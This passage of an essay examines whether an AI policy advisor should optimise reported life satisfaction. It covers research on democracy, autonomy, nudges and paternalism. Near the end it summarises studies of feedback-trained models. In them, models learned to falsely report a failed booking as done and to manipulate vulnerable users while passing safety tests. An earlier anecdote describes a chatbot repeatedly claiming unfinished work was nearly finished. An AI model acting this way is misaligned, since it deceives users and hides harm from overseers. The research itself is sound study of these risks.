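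Frequent votes were associated with greater satisfaction with how democracy works, though the evidence was only moderately strong. People who were satisfied with democracy were barely more satisfied with their lives (correlation 0.09). Foreigners were less satisfied than the Swiss with their lives but more satisfied with Swiss democracy, which doesn't fit well with the theory that they miss out on the pleasure of voting. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that a link to personal happiness was unlikely because politics is secondary in most people's lives.

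Having more referendums may make people more satisfied with their democracy without noticeably making them more satisfied with their lives. An advisor that counted only life satisfaction would have little reason to keep the extra referendums. The Swiss studies can't show what would happen if people lost the vote altogether, because every Swiss citizen has extensive voting rights at the national level.

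### Comparing countries

Political rights vary far more between countries than between cantons. Earlier studies of about 40 countries had found that people in democracies were happier, but the link disappeared once researchers controlled for national income. *Is It Culture or Democracy?* (Dorn, Fischer and colleagues, 2007) used a 1998 survey of nearly 26,000 people in 28 countries that recorded household income. The paper also controlled for religion and each country's main language.

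This time the link remained. One of the measures came from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties. One more point on its seven-point scale raised a poor person's chance of being "very happy" by as much as an extra $7,000 a year would. The effect was stronger in countries that were already democratic in 1988.

But most countries in the sample that were undemocratic in 1988 had communist governments, and by 1998 their people had lived through years of economic upheaval. Current income doesn't capture the loss of savings or a secure job, so some of the unhappiness the study attributes to a short history of democracy could have come from those losses.

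The *World Happiness Report* covers many more countries but relies on what people say about their own freedom. Respondents rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life, and say whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In recent editions, a country where the share of people satisfied with their freedom is ten percentage points higher would be expected to score 0.10 to 0.15 points higher on the ladder, with income, health, social support and other factors equal.

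This is weak evidence that freedom makes people happy. Someone in a good mood will probably give cheerful answers to both questions, and people who are content for other reasons may feel freer. The report addresses individual moods by using half of a country's respondents to measure freedom and the other half to measure happiness, which hardly weakened the link. But this doesn't correct for the possibility that a whole country tends to answer surveys positively. The freedom question is also about satisfaction, so the correlation is partly between two kinds of contentment.

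People can also feel more in control than they are. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Many felt the chatbots had given them more power over their lives, although fewer reported gains in dealing with institutions. One business owner still felt this way after her chatbot said it would make a presentation for investors, repeatedly told her it was nearly finished, and then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. The researchers warn that people may feel more agency without any material or lasting increase in what they can do.

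### Autonomy in everyday life

Most of the research on personal control comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s. According to the theory, people do worse when they lack autonomy, competence or relatedness, the same three needs Wachter and colleagues used in their proposal for AI subsidies. Autonomy again means endorsing what one does, even if someone else suggested it.

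In a 2000 study, Harry Reis and colleagues had 76 students keep diaries for two weeks. The students felt better than usual on days when they had acted more autonomously. Comparing each student's days with one another removes lasting differences in how students use a rating scale, though a good mood could still make a day feel freer. In other studies, people who reported more autonomy also reported higher wellbeing, with correlations typically between 0.4 and 0.5.

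Experiments are better evidence of cause. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported a study of 91 residents of an American nursing home. Staff told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. On another floor, staff told residents that it was the home's job to make them happy, gave them a plant that the nurses would water and assigned them a film night. Three weeks later, the residents with more control reported being happier and were more active and alert. Since the experiment compared only two floors, other differences between the floors might explain part of the result.

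In Richard Schulz's study of 40 retirement home residents, those who could decide when a student visited them did better than those whose visitors turned up at random, but so did residents who were only told in advance when the visitor would come. Both of these groups declined after the visits stopped. In home care, an automatic system could give people a reliable timetable without giving them any say over it, and might get most of the gain in contentment that way.

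Some psychologists suspect that the emphasis on autonomy reflects Western, and particularly American, values. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found in 1999 that white American children worked longest on puzzles they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children worked longest on puzzles they believed their mothers had chosen. Defenders of the theory reply that a child who wholeheartedly endorses her mother's choice is still acting autonomously. The broader evidence mostly supports them. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 1,000 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, and found that those who experienced more autonomy had higher wellbeing in all four countries, whether or not they said they wanted more of it.

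But the reply depends on the narrow sense of autonomy, in which people can be autonomous without having any way to reject a decision. The theory's findings give governments a good reason not to pressure people or treat them as incapable. They give much less support to letting people appeal decisions, which matters most to those who don't endorse the decision.

### What Americans would choose

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) studied whether people would give up some contentment to get other things. They collected 136 aspects of a good life from philosophy, psychology and economics, including happiness, life satisfaction, health, relationships, morality and various freedoms. Then they asked more than 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in only a few of these aspects.

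One option might offer slightly more life satisfaction, for example, and the other slightly more freedom of choice, with everything else the same. Someone who wanted only satisfaction would always take the first. The researchers varied the aspects and the amounts at random, so the pattern of choices shows how much weight people give to a small improvement in each. With those weights, a change in someone's wellbeing is roughly

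Δu ≈ m₁Δw₁ + m₂Δw₂ + … + m_JΔw_J

where Δw is the change in an aspect, m is its weight and J is the number of aspects. If satisfaction were all that people wanted, every other weight would be zero.

In choices about their own lives, people gave high weights to happiness, life satisfaction and health. But several things that governments measure less often had weights at least as high:

- their family's wellbeing and happiness, and the quality of family relationships
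- financial and physical security, and security about the future
- being a moral person and having a meaningful life
- having options, which covered both freedom of choice and resources.

In other questions, people voted between two policies that would affect everyone in the country. The same aspects had high weights, but so did political rights, along with other people's morality and compassion towards the poor and others who struggle. Most of the main results held across demographic groups and political views. People seem to care more about political rights when deciding for the country than when deciding for themselves, which may be one reason referendums do so little for personal satisfaction in Switzerland.

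People may have chosen freedom only because they expected it to make them happier. To rule this out, the survey instructed respondents to assume that happiness stayed the same unless the question said otherwise, but they may not have done so. In an earlier study, from 2012, Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball, with Alex Rees-Jones, addressed this more directly by asking people both what they would choose and what would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. When they didn't, control over one's life was one of the things that helped explain the choice.

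The exact weights are less reliable than the finding that they aren't zero. The internet sample was diverse but not representative, nobody had to live with their choices, and voting for compassion sounds better than voting for comfort. Aspects also overlap, so someone who picks "life satisfaction" may be thinking partly of family or freedom. And the weights apply only to small changes from how people live now, so they can't measure how much an American would want in return for losing the right to vote.

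Benjamin and colleagues suggest that their results give some support to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought most people would put basic rights ahead of other goods. The support is limited because Rawls would not let a government trade basic rights for extra income at all, whereas if rights have a finite weight, a large enough gain in something else can outweigh their loss. If political rights had a weight of 2 and happiness a weight of 1, an advisor would accept a one-point loss in political rights for a gain of more than two points in happiness.

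Still, this is the clearest evidence that people want more than contentment. A government that defends satisfaction scores as a way to respect people's own priorities has to explain why it leaves out things those people would give up satisfaction to have. It could use this method to ask its own citizens how to weight a list of goals, instead of leaving the weights out, as New Zealand's framework did, or leaving the choice to experts or a model's training.

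### When more say makes people less happy

Choosing can be unpleasant, particularly when there are many options. In a well-known experiment that Iyengar and Lepper published in 2000, shoppers could taste jams at a stall in a Californian grocery shop. When the stall had six jams, 30% of those who stopped bought one, compared with 3% when it had 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on choice overload in 2010, the average effect was close to zero. Later work suggests that overload is most likely when the options are hard to compare and people don't know what they want. Those conditions are common in social care, and may help explain why older people in the English trial of personal budgets reported worse wellbeing. Fewer or clearer options would help with overload without taking away anyone's right to choose.

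Some choices are painful even when there are few options. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made that decision themselves, while in France the doctors usually had. The American parents expressed more guilt and doubt, yet they did not wish that the doctors had decided for them. The sample was small and the two countries differ in other ways. But an advisor that minimised distress would take the decision away from parents who said they wanted to keep it.

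People can also be content with very few political rights. The 2025 *World Happiness Report* ranked the United Arab Emirates 21st in the world, just ahead of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Freedom House gave the country 18 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties that year. About nine in ten residents say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Most residents are foreigners who moved there for work, and some people may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. Others may have stopped wanting a political voice because they couldn't have one (an adaptive preference), or may never have cared much about one. In any case, an advisor looking only at satisfaction would find little wrong with the country's political system and might recommend it to other countries.

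Contesting a decision can also make people unhappy. Mild activism seems harmless or even pleasant. In 2009, Malte Klar and Tim Kasser reported that students felt more energetic after writing to a university cafeteria about the ethics of its food than after writing about its taste. But when Michael Ni and colleagues (2020) followed a large group of adults in Hong Kong, they found that 11% had probable depression during the large protests of 2019, compared with about 2% between 2009 and 2014. The distress may have come from the violence, the dispute itself or fear about the city's future, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

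An advisor that judged Hong Kong's options by people's satisfaction would count the protests as a serious harm. It would rate a government that calmed people by answering their complaints the same as one that made protest too dangerous, if satisfaction scores recovered equally under both.

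## When may a government steer people for their own good?

Having more say doesn't reliably make people happier, so an AI advisor that aims at contentment will sometimes recommend taking a choice away from them, or arranging it so that most people pick the option that should satisfy them. Both are forms of paternalism, which means interfering with or steering people's choices for their own good without their consent. The debate about when a government may do this usually starts with John Stuart Mill.

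### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may coerce people, whether by law or social pressure, only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel or punish them: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Almost anything people do affects someone else eventually, so Mill limited this protection to conduct that directly affects only the person concerned, or others who freely agree to it.

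Mill, a utilitarian like Bentham, defended this freedom on grounds of utility rather than natural right. But he understood utility as people's permanent interests as beings who can improve, so he had to show that freedom serves those interests. He gave two main reasons. People care more about their own lives than anyone else does and know far more about them, while officials have to rely on general assumptions that may not fit. People also develop judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. The first reason weakens if somebody else really does know better, but the second still holds, because a person who follows excellent advice without thinking gets no practice at choosing.

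Mill made exceptions to the harm principle for children and for whole peoples he considered too backward to improve through discussion. He thought despotism over such peoples was legitimate if it improved them. This was a practical question for him, because he worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. The second exception also shows how a government can get around the principle by deciding that the people it wants to control aren't competent to choose.

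### Soft and hard, means and ends

Philosophers and economists both distinguish soft from hard paternalism, but they define the terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the philosophers' version with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist might stop him even if he does. In *The Storrs Lectures* (2013), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, uses the terms for how much a measure burdens people. He calls a warning soft and a fine hard, with many degrees in between. Policy debates mostly follow Sunstein's usage.

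Paternalists can also interfere with people's means or with their ends. A seat belt law serves the ends of a driver who wants to be safe but forgets to buckle up. But a helmet law overrides the ends of a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair than lower his risk of injury. Sunstein compares paternalism about means to a satnav, which suggests a route but lets the driver choose the destination.

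The distinction between correcting people's means and overriding their ends depends on how one describes the end. Even a ban on cigarettes only corrects a smoker's means if her end is to have a good life, but it overrides her end if that end is to smoke this cigarette now. An advisor that aims at life satisfaction in effect assigns that end to everyone, so all its recommendations look like corrections of means. But the Americans whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed also wanted security, meaning and freedom, and for some of them the recommendations would override an end.

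A government can apply some measures person by person, but others only to a whole population. A council can give each disabled adult a different care package and let them change it, but it can't put fluoride in the water of only those who agree. Collective measures need a collective decision, and voters may choose to bind themselves. People who vote for a seat-belt law because they know they are careless have consented to it, but the law is still paternalistic towards those who voted against it.

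### Automatic pension enrolment

In 2003 Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed libertarian paternalism, in which governments and employers steer people towards better choices without removing any options. Their tool is the nudge, a change in how a choice is set up that predictably affects what people do without forbidding any options or significantly changing the financial incentives.

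The standard example is the workplace pension. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company where employees had to fill in a form to join the pension plan. The company then made membership the default for new employees, paying 3% of their salary into the plan unless they filled in a form to leave. The plan's financial terms stayed the same. Among employees hired in the year before the change, 49% took part, compared with 86% of those hired after it.

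So about 37 in every 100 employees would save under one default and not under the other. Thaler and Sunstein would argue that most of them had meant to save and never got round to it, and that anyone who objected could opt out. The company could avoid setting a default by making every new employee answer yes or no, though this imposes a small burden. So Thaler and Sunstein aren't quite right that a form has to have a default and that the company therefore can't avoid influencing people.

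The default didn't suit everyone. Many employees stayed at 3%, including some who would otherwise have chosen to save more. An employee with credit card debt at 20% interest would usually do better to pay it off before saving.

### Conly's coercion and Sugden's doubt

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges don't go far enough. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that leaving them to ruin their own plans does not respect them. She objects that nudges manipulate people and still let many of them fail, so she would rather have the government ban cigarettes than nudge smokers to quit. She sets four conditions for coercion: the activity must really conflict with people's long-term aims, the measure must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and there must be no more efficient alternative.

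Whether coercion beats a nudge depends partly on how much people differ. Suppose that saving for a pension is worth £200 a year to 900 of a company's employees, but costs the other 100 £500 a year because they have expensive debts. If the government makes everyone save, the total gain is

900 × £200 − 100 × £500 = £130,000

With automatic enrolment, suppose that 90 of the 900 leave by mistake and 60 of the 100 leave for good reason. The gain is then

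810 × £200 − 40 × £500 = £142,000

The nudge does better because it lets people opt out if saving doesn't suit them. If all 1,000 employees benefited from saving and 100 still opted out by mistake, compulsion would do better, by £200,000 to £180,000. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) broadly agrees that nudges often have the advantage when people differ, and that coercion has a stronger case when all or most of them make mistakes. If people differ but are well informed and unbiased, he thinks it makes sense to leave them alone. These comparisons count only welfare, so they give no weight to freedom for its own sake.

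They also assume that somebody knows what is good for each employee, which the economist Robert Sugden doubts. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement. But suppose a woman in a cafeteria takes fruit or cake depending on which comes first. Her judgement changes with the order, so a planner who says that she "truly" prefers fruit is imagining a perfectly rational person inside her and guessing what that person would choose. In 2016, Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner person. Even if the woman had no lapses of attention or self-control, there might be no fact about which dessert she would want.

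Sunstein replied in 2018 that many nudges don't depend on hidden preferences. A driver with a satnav has already chosen where to go, and many smokers say they want to quit. This is a good answer where people have stated an aim and stand by it, but a much weaker one where the aim changes with how the options are presented. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), Sunstein says that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives if those choices are well informed and sufficiently free from bias. Applying that test still requires someone to decide what counts as a bias.

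Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes mistakes by a person's own standards, including those of their "true" self, from mistakes by an outside standard. If Sugden is right, a planner who has to construct the true self uses an outside standard without admitting it. An AI advisor could do this on a large scale, for example by treating whichever choice leads to higher satisfaction scores as the one people really wanted.

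### How much nudges do

In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of earlier research on nudges. It covered over 200 studies and over 440 separate effects, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who received a nudge was ahead of about 67% of those who didn't.

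But journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies is probably too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They estimated how much less likely journals were to publish weak results, and checked whether imprecise studies tended to report larger effects. They then averaged many statistical models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only about 52% of people who weren't nudged. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11.

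| Type of nudge | Average in published studies | Corrected for publication bias | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The paper's title overstates its results. In the first corrected analysis, a small average effect fitted the data about as well as no effect, and the second analysis favoured some effect by roughly three to one. Effects also varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, the title of another reply to Mertens by Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), is a better summary. Defaults look the most promising. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge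 and sludge* puts their average effect at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00.

Governments have better evidence from their own trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analyses all 126 randomised trials by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people. These teams design nudges for public bodies, for example to get more people to take up a benefit. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from a baseline of about 17.5%. In trials published in academic journals, the average rise was 8.7 points, from about 26%. A ministry that sent a letter to 1,000 people could therefore expect 14 extra responses based on the nudge units' trials, compared with 87 based on the published ones.

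DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small trials. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges themselves. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* explains that the researchers had the full record of the nudge units' trials, so the units' figure should be largely free of the journals' selection. Fourteen extra responses can still be worth having if a letter costs almost nothing.

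In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' results, while professional nudge designers predicted them almost perfectly. An AI advisor that learned about nudges from journals could easily overestimate them too. An advisor that ranks evidence as Policy Atlas does, with systematic reviews at the top, could make the same mistake, because it would rank the uncorrected meta-analysis above a nudge unit's own trial.

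The results in the table are awkward for libertarian paternalism. Labels, which give people something to think about, seem to have almost no effect. Defaults have more, but mainly on people who never stop to consider the choice.

### Sunstein's choice engines

A nudge can also have the least effect on the people who need it most. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks lead people with good self-control to drink less but have a much smaller effect on those without it, and the average person would pay about a dollar not to see them. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, proposes that AI could fix this by tailoring recommendations to each person, using a "choice engine" that first asks about their circumstances and preferences. A driver who looks only at the purchase price might learn that a car costing $800 more would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years. If she already knew that and preferred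 the cheaper car for its looks, the engine could leave her choice alone.

Some choice engines would only offer a menu. Others would add warnings and extra clicks before a choice they rated as unwise, and the most paternalistic would block it. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that people should keep a high degree of freedom, because they care about different things, and that the law should protect them from deception and manipulation. He suggests that regulators could ban hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than another in every respect. If these safeguards hold, he argues, choice engines could make people freer as well as better off. He also acknowledges that an engine could have too little information about its users, be biased, or serve a company that profits from people's mistakes.

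Trials of ordinary nudges don't show whether personalised advice would work. It might do far more than a standard letter, because it could reach only the people who need it. It might also do more harm, particularly if the system giving it has learned in training that manipulation is rewarded.

### The case against steering by AI

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that personalisation undermines one of Sunstein's safeguards. Everyone can see the same warning on a bottle, complain about it and campaign to remove it. If an AI shows each person a different message, people no longer have a shared experience to argue about. Like a cookie banner, a general notice that the system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would help little.

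His larger worry is that steering people makes it harder for societies to learn. Prices and scientific knowledge come from many people who try things, notice what goes wrong and adjust. A system that steers everyone relies on a particular picture of how the world works, and the more people see their choices through it, the fewer will discover where it is wrong. Koralus applies this to pensions. In the mid-20th century, many employers promised a fixed pension, so employees had little reason to learn about investing and were badly prepared when those pensions disappeared. Automatic enrolment solves part of the problem, but it may leave people less able to cope with the next change.

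Koralus argues that this loss occurs but does not measure it. The argument also applies much more to a single system that guides a whole country than to several competing systems that people can switch between.

Koralus wants AI to act like a good philosophy tutor, who asks the questions a person needs to consider and leaves the answer to them. He thinks a judgement is a person's own if they would still hold it after considering the relevant questions, even if someone else raised those questions. He recognises that a tutor can also steer people by choosing the questions, and he wants people to own and control their AI systems so that nobody else chooses the questions for them.

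The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists, published *Brave New Nudge* (2026) in reply to *Liberal AI*. It argues that AI might overturn Mill's claim that people know their own lives best, which Sunstein relies on, but can't overturn Mill's second reason for freedom, that people learn to judge by judging. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on every important decision for ten years could still refuse it, but would no longer have the judgement to know when they should. The engine also has to classify each wish as a preference or a bias, so over time people may come to want what it recommends, and every measure of their satisfaction will then look good. This is close to Sugden's objection, except that the engine may eventually create the "true" preferences it is supposed to find.

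Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. This supports the claim about practice, though the experiment concerned mathematics, and judging what matters in life may be different. Other students used a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice and not significantly worse on the exam. The harm therefore depends a lot on the chatbot's design, which is encouraging for Koralus's tutor.

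Sunstein could reply that people have always delegated choices to doctors, friends and consumer magazines, and that someone who spends less time comparing fridges has more time for decisions that matter to her. He could add that people without a choice engine often rely on a salesperson rather than on calm reflection. In *The Storrs Lectures*, he had already listed the loss of learning among the objections to paternalism, and answered that this objection depends on facts that vary from case to case.

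These replies seem sufficient for fridges. They are much less convincing for a system that a government requires people to use for their health, work and money, because people haven't chosen to delegate those decisions and have few other places to practise making them.

### Steering citizens and steering ministers

An AI advisor might recommend that a minister nudge citizens, or it might nudge the minister. Suppose it proposes that disabled adults receive a standard care package unless they ask for a personal budget. This would nudge citizens, but the minister would have to announce and defend the default, and people could campaign against it or opt out. The advisor would nudge the minister if it listed the standard package first, described it as "proven" and put the personal budget under "higher-cost alternatives", and the public might never find out.

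Nudging a minister isn't really paternalism, because the advisor isn't acting for the minister's own good. Ministers decide on behalf of citizens, who bear the consequences if someone steers the minister. Citizens also lose some of the control that Pettit thinks they need over their government, since they can contest a policy but not an advisor's ranking of options that they have never seen.

Even a small influence on a minister can matter more than the same influence on citizens. If a default raises take-up of a standard package by 1.4 percentage points among 10,000 people, about 140 more of them take it, and each can leave. If the order of an advisor's list makes a minister 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose automatic support with no appeal for those 10,000 people, the expected number affected is also 140. But the minister's choice affects either all of them or none, and if it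 affects them, they can't leave. If many ministries use the same advisor, they may all lean the same way.

Some option has to come first on any list, as Sunstein could point out, but a ministry can reduce the influence of the order by having the advisor present the options in several orders, or by having officials write down their priorities before they see a ranking. Neither is practical for millions of citizens filling in a form, so steering a minister is harder to justify than setting a default for citizens.

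### Telling help from steering

Help and steering can look the same to an observer, since in both cases someone follows a suggestion. One can tell them apart by asking whether the influence is disclosed, whether people can easily refuse it, and whether they would approve of it after thinking it over.

Disclosure must cover both the system's goal and what it did in the particular case. Most advisors would need to improve, since the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested seldom disclosed a view of their own when they argued against the user's. If a system personalises its messages, someone outside it also needs to see the full range of them to tell whether it treats people differently.

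Refusing is harder for some people than for others. Most people can easily fill in a ten-minute form to opt out, but someone who can't read it and has nobody to help can't opt out at all. If almost nobody opts out, people may be content or they may be unable to manage it, so a government should check how many try and give up.

Whether people would endorse the influence is the hardest to establish, because of Sugden's objection. An advisor should tell actual people how the system influenced them, give them the arguments against that influence, and ask whether they endorse it, rather than predict what an ideally rational version of each person would say. The survey should include people who have never used the system, in case it has changed what its users want. It should also ask about more than satisfaction, because people may want to keep even a painful choice, as the bereaved American parents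 did.

Automatic pension enrolment can pass on all three counts if employers explain it and make it easy to leave. Automatic care with no appeal fails, even if most people are grateful for it, because they can't refuse it. An advisor that quietly puts the option it favours first fails on disclosure, and a minister can't refuse an influence they haven't noticed. Seat-belt laws also fail, since a driver who refuses pays a fine. They may still be justified, but as coercion, which a parliament has to debate openly and can repeal.

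## What happens when an AI optimises reported satisfaction?

An AI advisor that aims at reported satisfaction may steer people even if nobody asks it to, because it is often easier to change their answers than to improve their lives. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England who was writing about the money supply, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

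A satisfaction score is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Scores usually rise when lives improve, so they are informative as long as nobody is trying to push them up. Someone who is trying has at least five ways to do it:

- improve people's lives
- lower their expectations, for instance by telling them how much worse things are elsewhere
- change who answers, by losing touch with the unhappiest people
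- change how people use the scale, perhaps by asking a cheerful question just before the one about satisfaction
- change what people want, so that they come to want what they already have.

### Why the score doesn't favour better lives

Suppose a council wants to raise the average satisfaction of the 2,000 disabled adults it supports, which is 6.0. Its advisor estimates what each option would add to the average and what it would cost. Extra hours of help would add 0.3 points and cost £4 million. Moving the survey online would cost £20,000. If 200 people can't use the website, and their average score is 3, the average among the rest is

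(2,000 × 6.0 − 200 × 3.0) / 1,800 = 6.33

The online survey adds slightly more than the extra help, for one two-hundredth of the price, and nobody's life has changed.

The advisor's calculation includes each option's effect on the average, in points, and its cost in pounds, but not why the average would move. The advisor therefore ranks the online survey first, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. If the two options had the same cost and effect, it would have no basis for choosing between them. It puts improving people's lives first only when that is the cheapest way to raise the average, which it often isn't because carers have to be paid.

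A human official would throw out the survey trick at once, but other shortcuts look more respectable. A letter that tells people they can appeal also tells some of them that the council may have made a mistake in their case. An advisor might predict, quite correctly, that leaving out this paragraph would raise satisfaction, and recommend a shorter letter. The more options a system can search, the more shortcuts of this kind it is likely to find. (Governments can find them without any AI, as Frey and Stutzer warned.)

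The council can block some of these routes by keeping the survey's sample and wording the same. It can't keep people's expectations and wants the same, because good policies change those too. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, wanted more after the government programme than before it.

### Whose preferences count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. In the standard model of an AI system that serves a person, a reward function R scores each event by how much the person likes it, and the system looks for the actions with the highest total. Carroll and colleagues give the person several reward functions, one for each state of mind, θ, that the system's actions could lead to. Over two years the total becomes

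U = R_θ₁(year 1) + R_θ₂(year 2)

and somebody has to decide which states of mind θ₁ and θ₂ should be.

Suppose a woman controls her own care budget and rates her life 7. In the first year, an AI system can leave her alone or send her personalised messages about how tiring budgets are and how few people manage them well. If it sends them, the messages annoy her and she rates that year 6, but they persuade her to switch to automatic care in the second year. She then rates her life 9, although before the messages she would have given automatic care only a 4. Looking back, she is grateful for the messages and raises her rating of the first year to 8.

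| Whose ratings count | Left alone | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time | 7 + 7 = 14 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Hers at the end | 7 + 7 = 14 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Hers at the start | 7 + 7 = 14 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

If her ratings at the time or at the end count, the system should persuade her. Adding up WELLBYs uses her ratings at the time, since she answers each year's survey as the person she is that year. The further ahead the system plans, the more it gains by persuading her, because each additional year adds 9 points instead of 7. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person can change only once. If the best average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

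Using the first woman's initial ratings protects her from manipulation, but the same rule would keep useful help from a second woman with identical ratings. This woman has always had automatic care and doesn't like the idea of managing a budget. The messages explain her rights and offer her someone to help with the planning. She finds them annoying in the first year, but in the second she has her own carers, rates her life 9 and would never go back. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing an AI that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist with an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman into exercising. The two cases are mathematically identical, but most people would judge them differently.

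The paper compares eight rules in all. The other five are to use the preferences the person would have had without the AI, to forbid any change in those preferences, to look only one step ahead, to pick one version of the person as the judge, and to accept only plans that every version rates at least as highly as doing nothing. In the two-year example, four of these leave the woman alone in both stories. The exception is picking one version as the judge, which gives whatever answer the picker prefers.

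The cautious rules can also fail in the other direction. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man whose great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that used his initial ratings would push him into that life and keep him there. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the benefit is immediate and the reader loses trust only later.

The examples show that ratings alone can't distinguish education from manipulation, because ratings don't record how people's preferences changed, including whether the system disclosed its influence and whether people could refuse it. The examples don't prove that a ninth rule would fail as the other eight did, and all their ratings are invented. Someone who believes that only experienced satisfaction matters could also accept the first row of the table and say that persuading the woman was right, since she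 ended up happier. That position is consistent, but it lets the system shape the preferences by which it is judged.

Public services already shape what people expect, so leaving them as they are also influences people. A rule to do nothing unless every version of every citizen agrees would protect the existing system, whether good or bad.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a model learned this kind of influence. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more of what had earned approval and less of what hadn't. Harmful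 behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described temptations such as taking drugs, and the researchers made only some of them open to manipulation. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their worst ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earned the most approval possible, because the other 98% would have marked the model down for encouraging them.

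The safeguards only partly worked. When Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, the model stayed about as harmful in the drug conversations but did better on standard safety tests. When they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began asking users whether they really wanted to travel. The harmful models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

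The researchers had designed these users to be exploitable, and no real people took part, so we can't tell from the experiment how common such behaviour is. The models were also small for their time, though one with 27 billion parameters behaved the same way. The experiment does show that developers can produce a manipulative system without wanting one. The booking assistant's second strategy is more worrying for public services. A benefits system that learned from claimants' ratings could raise those ratings by talking people with difficult cases out of applying, because those people would never rate a decision.

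### What real conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems among real users. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The classifiers looked for conversations that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the model's, or leading them to act against their own values.

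Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day. A typical severe case was a chatbot confirming a user's belief that people were persecuting them. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software.

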